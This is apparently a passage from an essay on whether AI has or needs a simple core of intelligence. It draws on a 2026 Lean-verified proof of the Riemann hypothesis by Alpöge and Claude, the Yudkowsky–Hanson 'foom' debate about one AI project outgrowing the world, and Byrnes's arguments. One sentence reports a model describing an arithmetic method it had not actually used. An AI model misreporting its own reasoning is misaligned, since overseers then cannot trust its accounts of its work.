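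His explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, emphasizes the story most. Human thinking, he said, "is primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically translating prompts into output. This condition isn't entirely new, although it can look as if he added it once machines had become good at producing answers. The 2012 essay already said that a thinking machine must control its own learning, and Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, wanted such machines to be free to make their own conjectures. But the 2012 essay defined a person by the ability to create explanations, and gave less emphasis to choosing what to explain.

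### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title makes fun of a dismissive name for language models. Suppose each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498, about 129 fewer. According to the hypothesis, the error up to any number n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 for a million.

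On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

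*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge at length on who did what. Alpöge started from a toy setting, much as Minsky or Hofstadter might have done. He says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in it, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, making tens of suggestions that amazed him. His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. It begins with an OpenAI announcement about "Stepanov determinants", so some of the groundwork apparently came from another company's model.

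### The idea in the proof

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov from 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of primes, it concerns the number of solutions that an equation in two unknowns has in a finite number system with q elements. The answer should differ from q by no more than a modest multiple of √q. Leaving out constants and some technicalities, his method works like this:

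1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to count many times over. The polynomial (x − 3)², for example, has a zero at 3 that counts twice. Mathematicians call this number the multiplicity.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If every solution has multiplicity m, there can be at most D/m solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,020,000 whose zeros all have multiplicity 100 has no more than 10,200 of them.
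4. Choose m to make this limit as tight as possible. A higher multiplicity helps, but it also requires a polynomial of higher degree. The limit comes to about q + m + q/m.

Suppose q is 10,000. The limit exceeds q by 1,010 with a multiplicity of either 10 or 1,000. The best choice is 100, the square root of q, where the excess is 200.

This doesn't carry over to the primes because multiplicity depends on differentiation. A zero counts twice if the polynomial's derivative is zero there as well. We can differentiate x², but there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 9.

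Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another with a different symmetry. They chained many lifts together, each mimicking what multiplicity does in Stepanov's proof. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He may have been thinking of Stepanov's trade-off, where the best multiplicity is also a square root.

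Both ingredients are decades old, and mathematicians have long used finite number systems as a guide to the whole numbers. Using one ingredient to do the other's job, on a scale that grows with the problem, seems to be new. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that he was fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. As Alpöge describes it, the idea is closer to a new connection. Hofstadter would recognise it as a slippage, in which "link in a chain" replaces "multiplicity" under the pressure of a new situation but plays the same role.

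This assessment relies heavily on a short account by an employee of the company that built the model. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, wrote two days after the announcement that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. That is hard to reconcile with the chain of theta lifts, unless new combinations of known techniques don't count, and very little human mathematics would meet that standard.

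### With and without a mathematician

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge spent months steering the work, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He is probably right about this proof. Alpöge chose the toy setting and recognised which part of the real problem resembled it, and such choices matter a great deal in research.

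But OpenAI's model needed much less help with easier problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on October 6, released 722 of its manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In most of these cases, people supplied the question and the existing mathematics, and the model supplied the argument. However, the model made reportable progress on fewer than one problem in ten, which suggests there was still plenty of work for a guide like Alpöge.

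Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise. The comparison is poor because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and do much else. His stronger objection is that biology and business have nothing like Lean and Mathlib. Hundreds of people or more spent years writing Mathlib's two million lines. Williams likewise suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

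### Proof and explanation

Deutsch used the word "explanation", and a correct proof may not explain much to anyone. Alpöge released no written version of the proof. He first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. He also admitted that most of it is probably unnecessary. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years.

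A readable text doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and a Lean version. Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the two do not correspond. The checker had therefore approved a different argument from the one people were reading. Similarly, when the model that added 36 and 59 was asked for its method, it described one it had not used.

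Still, length is a poor measure of whether a proof contains an explanation. The main idea of the Riemann proof, as Alpöge tells it, fits in a paragraph and includes a reason for using a chain of √X lifts, which is that each lift stands in for multiplicity. If Claude proposed the chain's length for that reason, as Alpöge says, it was doing something that looks a good deal like explaining. The proof would then run to 17 million lines mostly because every detail had to be made checkable and because much of it is untidy.

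AI models have also taken part in criticism, the other half of Deutsch's process. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

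### Choosing what to work on

People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the other famous problems long before any model worked on them. They had also developed theta lifts and most of the other concepts in the proof. Mathematicians spend much of their time deciding which questions deserve attention and inventing concepts that make them easier to think about. The results of 2026 provide much less evidence about whether AI can do this work.

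A small piece of evidence on the other side comes from an earlier attempt, described by Anthropic, in which someone asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a different result about the zeta function, the formula at the centre of the problem. It offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for this result, so Claude showed at least a modest form of judgement in noticing that it was worth reporting, though a person had chosen the project.

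Claude was much worse at judging the prospects of the successful attempt. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One forecast doesn't show much, and people did poorly too. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had speculated that one might come around 2050. If intelligence includes the ability to tell which research will work, neither Claude nor people showed much of it in this case.

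### Where the argument gives way

The fourth step of Deutsch's argument is the weakest. Nobody had to know a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to specify what would count as one, because Mathlib contained the statement and Lean could check whether a proof of it was valid. So programmers don't always have to make a discovery themselves before they can ask a machine for it. The step may still hold where no such checker exists. Dark matter is an intermediate case, because astronomers can test a theory against their measurements, but many bad theories would also pass.

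Whether the results count against the third step depends on how we describe the systems. If they only extract patterns from data, then extracting patterns is enough to produce new and correct mathematics, and the step is false for at least this kind of explanation. A defender of Deutsch could say that they do something else. A model proposes many arguments, other programs look for errors, and the next attempt builds on the arguments that survive. Developers train models on checkable problems in a similar way. This is recognisably conjecture and criticism, and on this reading Popper was right about how knowledge grows. But then engineers got there without waiting for philosophers, using the predictions and rewards that Deutsch had compared to medieval medicine.

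The claim that nobody can approach general AI by degrees is harder to test. The mathematical results did arrive by degrees. In May 2026 OpenAI's model settled a somewhat famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Navier–Stokes followed in September. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8), and a month later it proved the full version. Deutsch can reply that this is all progress in AI rather than AGI. But he would need to say what would count against that, since Popper himself held that a scientific theory must rule something out.

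The quantum gravity test does give him a definite answer, and it is hard for reasons beyond physics. To pass, a model would have to choose the problem without being told to and decide which of several consistent theories explains the world best, with few experiments to help and no equivalent of Lean. A scaled system should manage this before long if, as some think, explanation has already emerged from training and search. Those who think proving posed statements is a different ability should expect such systems to keep solving problems that people give them, however hard, but to fail this test.

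## Whether intelligence has a simple core at all

Deutsch reasoned that AI might be missing only one idea, because people and chimpanzees differ so little genetically. Two other writers had already argued at length about the same comparison without settling their dispute over how much remains to be discovered.

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they have to be a collection of special-case solutions. The word "efficient" excludes AIXI, which has a very short definition but can't be run on any computer. At one extreme, they quote McCarthy's estimate that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming last. At the other are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides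 and John Tooby, who think of the mind as a Swiss army knife.

Whether intelligence has a simple core affects what we should expect from AI. If intelligence rests on a few principles, human-level AI could arrive through a breakthrough, with little warning, and people might understand it well enough to make it safe. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, progress should be gradual and the resulting systems hard to understand.

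Even if intelligence has a simple core, progress may not be sudden. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about the disagreement, separates the claim that intelligence is simple from the claim that progress comes in a few large steps. Researchers might find a short learning rule early and then wait decades for computers fast enough to use it, which is roughly what happened with back-propagation.

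### Ten insights or a city

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether intelligence has a simple core, first on a blog in 2008 and then in person in 2011. Their official subject was whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but much of the argument depended on how many big discoveries about thinking were still to come.

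Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of Pearl's work on causality. He got this number by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much it left unexplained, a method he admitted was intuitive.

Yudkowsky's best argument was about chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated from ours about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas as ours. Chimpanzees also know useful things that most people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a stick. Yet only people do science. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest improvement in a mind's design, which he called its architecture, can outweigh millions of years of accumulated skills. He compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right still doesn't reach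 the person.

Hanson thought minds are powerful mainly because of their content, meaning all the facts, routines and strategies they hold. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better streets and subways, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the millions of people already doing specific things in it.

His favourite example was Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules and that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from EURISKO that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written statements covering roughly 100,000 concepts.

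Hanson attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to culture. Language allowed people to pass on discoveries, and he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support to accumulate. A small biological difference could then have enormous effects without any better method of thinking. He added that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them.

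The evidence about apes fits both accounts. Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up some human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother, but growing up around human culture did not make him a scientist, which favours Yudkowsky. In Hanson's favour, people with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without science, so the brain alone was not enough. Hanson also claimed that chimpanzees fail at human jobs largely because they refuse to take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson replied only that laboratories have plenty of undemanding work.

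Hanson made a stronger argument when he asked how many such improvements remain. Even if one change in design made culture possible, an isolated AI would need another change powerful enough to beat a whole civilisation that shares its discoveries. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) argued that this is unlikely because most of the value of innovation in other fields comes from many small improvements. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't answer this, since a large gain in the past is little evidence that more large gains remain.

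### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky once sounded more like Minsky. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain everything about the mind. In his view, a mind consists of specialised parts that depend on one another, much as a body depends on its heart and stops working without it, rather than just becoming less efficient.

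He opened that essay by noting that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 52 distinct areas on each side. In 2011 he cited the same 52 areas as a sign that the brain "just doesn't really look all that complicated", so the number is evidently compatible with either view.

Yudkowsky later wrote that in 2001 he hadn't believed in mathematical laws of intelligence and had thought in terms of techniques to collect. He came to regard probability theory as a law that governs good reasoning, rather than as one more tool. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he also criticised his 2002 self for simply dividing things between evolution and intelligence, like someone who divides fruit into apples and strawberries.

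He moved from expecting a great deal of necessary complexity to expecting a short list of deep ideas, but this change was smaller than it may look. He never took the simplest view, since he rejected a single essence in 2002 and said in 2011 that the number of missing insights was "definitely not one". A machine can also rest on a few principles and still have many parts, as a rocket does.

### Who predicted better

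*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the debate for predictions that later events could test. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local leap in AI ability. The table gives the paper's main verdicts.

| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | AI that people design | Slightly favoured computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky |
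| Sharing improvements between AI systems | Difficult | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | A main source of progress | Hanson |
| Human knowledge | A good design could skip much of it | Essential | Unclear |
| Insights needed | A few deep ones | Many small ones | Unclear |

The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He had estimated that a human-level mind could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Some readers disputed the scoring because they thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that a general learning method like today's neural networks should not have worked.

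Both sides have a point. Hanson was right that a capable system needs a huge amount of content, and modern language models get theirs from a large share of everything people have written. But he tied that need to the work of entering content statement by statement, as Lenat's team did, whereas language models absorbed it through a single training method. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a simpler design, and generalised more widely, than even he had argued for. That is a fair description of GPT-3, although the original debate does not seem to contain a clear prediction of it.

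AlphaGo Zero seemed to support Yudkowsky's view, since it needed no human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to need little content. More recent evidence supports Hanson's view that improvements spread between teams. Models from OpenAI and Google mastered ARC-AGI-3 within months of each other, which would be surprising if one team had found an insight that the others lacked.

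### What fits in a genome

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain can't be very complicated because the instructions for building it are short. The physicist Michael Nielsen worked through a version of this argument in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of the genome.
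2. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to specify. The whole difference is 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, which leaves 125 million bits.
4. English text contains about one bit of information per letter. The difference is therefore equivalent to 25 million words, or about 30 King James Bibles.
5. A brain has around 100 trillion connections. Describing each with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over 500 million times as much.

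The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. It has to specify general rules by which a brain grows and learns.

The first step needs updating because in 2025 an international team published complete genomes for six ape species. Single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees still come to about 1.5%, but between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not align one to one with another species' genome, depending on the pair compared. Even the lower figure is about 375 million base pairs, three times Nielsen's total. Much of this DNA consists of repeats and extra copies, so it takes much less information to describe than its length implies.

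The argument hardly depends on Nielsen's exact estimate. If we triple it, the description of the wiring is still nearly 200 million times longer. Since chimpanzees are also quite intelligent, we can drop the comparison with them and count every letter of human DNA instead. That comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and the wiring would still take over ten million times as much.

This calculation only sets an upper limit on the length of the inherited instructions. Twenty-five million words would fill 250 long novels, enough room for hundreds of separate mechanisms. The true core could be much shorter, but the calculation is no evidence that it is. The calculation also leaves out the information in the living cell that reads the DNA. This probably matters less, since yeast cells contain much of the same machinery and do not think.

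A newborn's genes also contain no French, algebra or knowledge of how to run a restaurant, which people learn from experience and from each other. The genome is therefore more like the short code that trains a neural network than like the huge network that results. The argument works well against the view that we inherit a vast store of detailed knowledge, but much less well against Hanson's view, because the vast store he describes can be learned.

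Despite his numbers, Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines or fewer, which puts him at odds with Sutton's hope for five pages. He still thinks researchers should act as if a very simple algorithm exists, because optimists try more things and discover more. This is sensible research advice, but it gives us no reason to believe the algorithm exists.

### One cortex or many specialists

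If evolution had found a general method of thinking, we might expect many parts of the brain to use it. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed something like this for the cortex, whose tissue has a similar layered structure almost everywhere.

An experiment with ferrets supports him. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. This region then developed groups of cells that responded to lines at particular angles. The groups formed a map like the one in normal visual cortex, though less orderly. The ferrets also learned to use this region to respond to flashes of light. As Nielsen points out, the tests measured only very crude vision, so we don't know how well the ferrets could see. In people born blind, the visual cortex similarly takes on other work,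 such as reading braille.

Minsky drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's variety. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described intelligence as the work of many simple processes, called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder turns on other agents to choose a spot, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks turns on others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky summed up his view as "The trick is that there is no trick." He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which clearly do different things.

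*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes an "ensemble" view, in which general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers working together. The evidence includes people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise objects, and much rarer cases of the reverse. Babies' abilities also narrow as they grow. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

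These findings show that adult brains have specialised parts, but not that evolution built each part separately. Babies see a lot of human faces and hardly any monkey faces, so a general learner would probably narrow in the same way. AlexNet's detectors also came to specialise, although they all learned by the same rule. Nielsen similarly replies to Minsky that different brain regions might all follow from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets follow from gravity.

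The cortex may work by a common principle, but none has been established. The cortex is also just one part of the brain, and the older structures beneath it influence what animals want, notice and learn. Even a uniform cortex could therefore be only one of several essential components.

Salamon and colleagues look for evidence in other animals. If every ability needed its own trick, a bigger brain should help little, because more copies of the existing circuits wouldn't supply the missing tricks. Yet bigger brains tend to go with greater ability, both within some species and between them. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard for evolution to find. But they also note that human brains are much better at ancient tasks such as seeing than at new ones such as long mental arithmetic,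 as we would expect if each ability needed its own trick. They conclude that the evidence weakly favours simple principles.

### No free lunch

Chollet argued against universal intelligence using one of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems from the 1990s. That theorem could seem to settle whether intelligence has a simple core.

A simple example shows why no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If every possible sequence is equally likely, then 0001 is as likely as 0000. A learner that expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will one that expects it to break, even after a million zeros.

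But most of the sequences in this average have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 binary digits can be shortened by more than ten digits, whatever compression method we fix in advance. In our world, by contrast, objects usually persist, nearby things tend to be alike, and the same physical laws hold everywhere. Salamon and colleagues therefore take the theorem to mean that general intelligence is possible only if the problems it solves share some general regularity. A learner can exploit that regularity without being good at predicting noise.

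The theorem rules out a core with no assumptions, but it doesn't determine how many assumptions a good learner needs, which is what people disagree about. Convolution is one assumption that helps with nearly all images. If a handful of such assumptions were enough for everything people do, the core would still be simple.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. He thinks companies make up for its absence with vast amounts of computation and engineering.

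Byrnes points to the human cortex as proof that a better method exists. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings and is made of about 100 million repeating units. The design has to fit in the genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet without further changes it produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He guesses that a machine running this algorithm on a single gaming GPU could learn to match a person.

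He also answers four objections. One is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He replies that simple ideas can be hard to find. Suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and statisticians were confused about causes for decades before Pearl and others offered an elegant framework. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

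Byrnes disagrees with those who expect language models to reach superhuman intelligence before any rival method is ready. He doesn't believe they will reach it, however much developers add to them, though he grants that he could be wrong and expects to find out soon. He also rejects the view that a new method would be just another type of machine learning, because it could need far less computation and be much harder to make safe. He expects language models to be useful tools for researchers seeking the new method rather than to discover it themselves, but says his main concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

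His claim about efficiency is the most persuasive. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. Chinchilla's training took about twice that, and Chinchilla was far less capable than an adult. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but people also learn language from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs. The brain is evidently more efficient, whether because of its learning algorithm or because of useful knowledge that evolution built in.

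Byrnes also cites deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no sign language to learn and created one with its own grammar. A language model trained without any language would not do that. However, he is comparing a community of children who want to communicate with a system that has nothing to communicate about. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simple agents that had to cooperate, and the agents developed symbols with consistent meanings without starting from any language. These symbols were much less rich than Nicaraguan Sign Language, but they show that neural networks can acquire a shared code without imitating one.

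The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to rest on a fairly compact idea that people had missed, which fits his point that simple ideas are hard to find. But a language model supplied much of that proof, which makes it harder to believe that such models will only be tools in the search for a better learning algorithm. None of the 2026 results required the new kind of AI that he was expecting.

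### Has training already found it?

People who reject Byrnes's conclusion can still accept that there is a core and say that researchers already have it. This reply has two versions.

In the first view, the core is the short training method, and everything else comes from data and computation. Supporters note that several network designs quite unlike the transformer have performed about as well when trained similarly, so the details of the design may not matter much. Byrnes could answer that these designs perform alike because they share the same limitation. Both explanations fit the facts, and only a design that clearly did better would show which is right.

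In the second version, training has built the core inside the network, but nobody has identified it yet. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so the automatic search that trains a neural network might find it too. Researchers have traced a few small mechanisms of this sort, such as the one in Llama 3 that handles abstract patterns. But models use a patchwork of rules for addition, which suggests that training can also produce a collection of special cases that works nearly as well.

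Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI won't climb a single scale from stupid to brilliant, and is likely to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. That describes current models well. But uneven abilities are weaker evidence against either version of a core than they might seem, because a general learner with a lot of practice at mathematics and very little at handling cups would have the same profile.

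Byrnes proposed a tougher test, in which an AI must found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Critics replied that hardly any person could do this either, and that most people work under a manager who assigns their tasks. He answered that groups of people do it with nobody else to guide them. The test is a reasonable standard for independence, but an AI could fail it because of poor memory or a lack of relevant experience just as easily as because of a missing core.

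### What researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

The respondents weren't asked what was missing, so Yudkowsky in 2011, with his ten insights, Minsky, with his hundreds of mechanisms, and Byrnes, with his one algorithm, could all have given the same answer. It's also unclear what counted as scaling up a current approach. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months when the report appeared, and one respondent might have included much more reinforcement learning while another thought only of bigger networks and more text. The respondents also answered before AI systems had mastered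 the ARC games or proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the survey is a poor guide to what they would say now.
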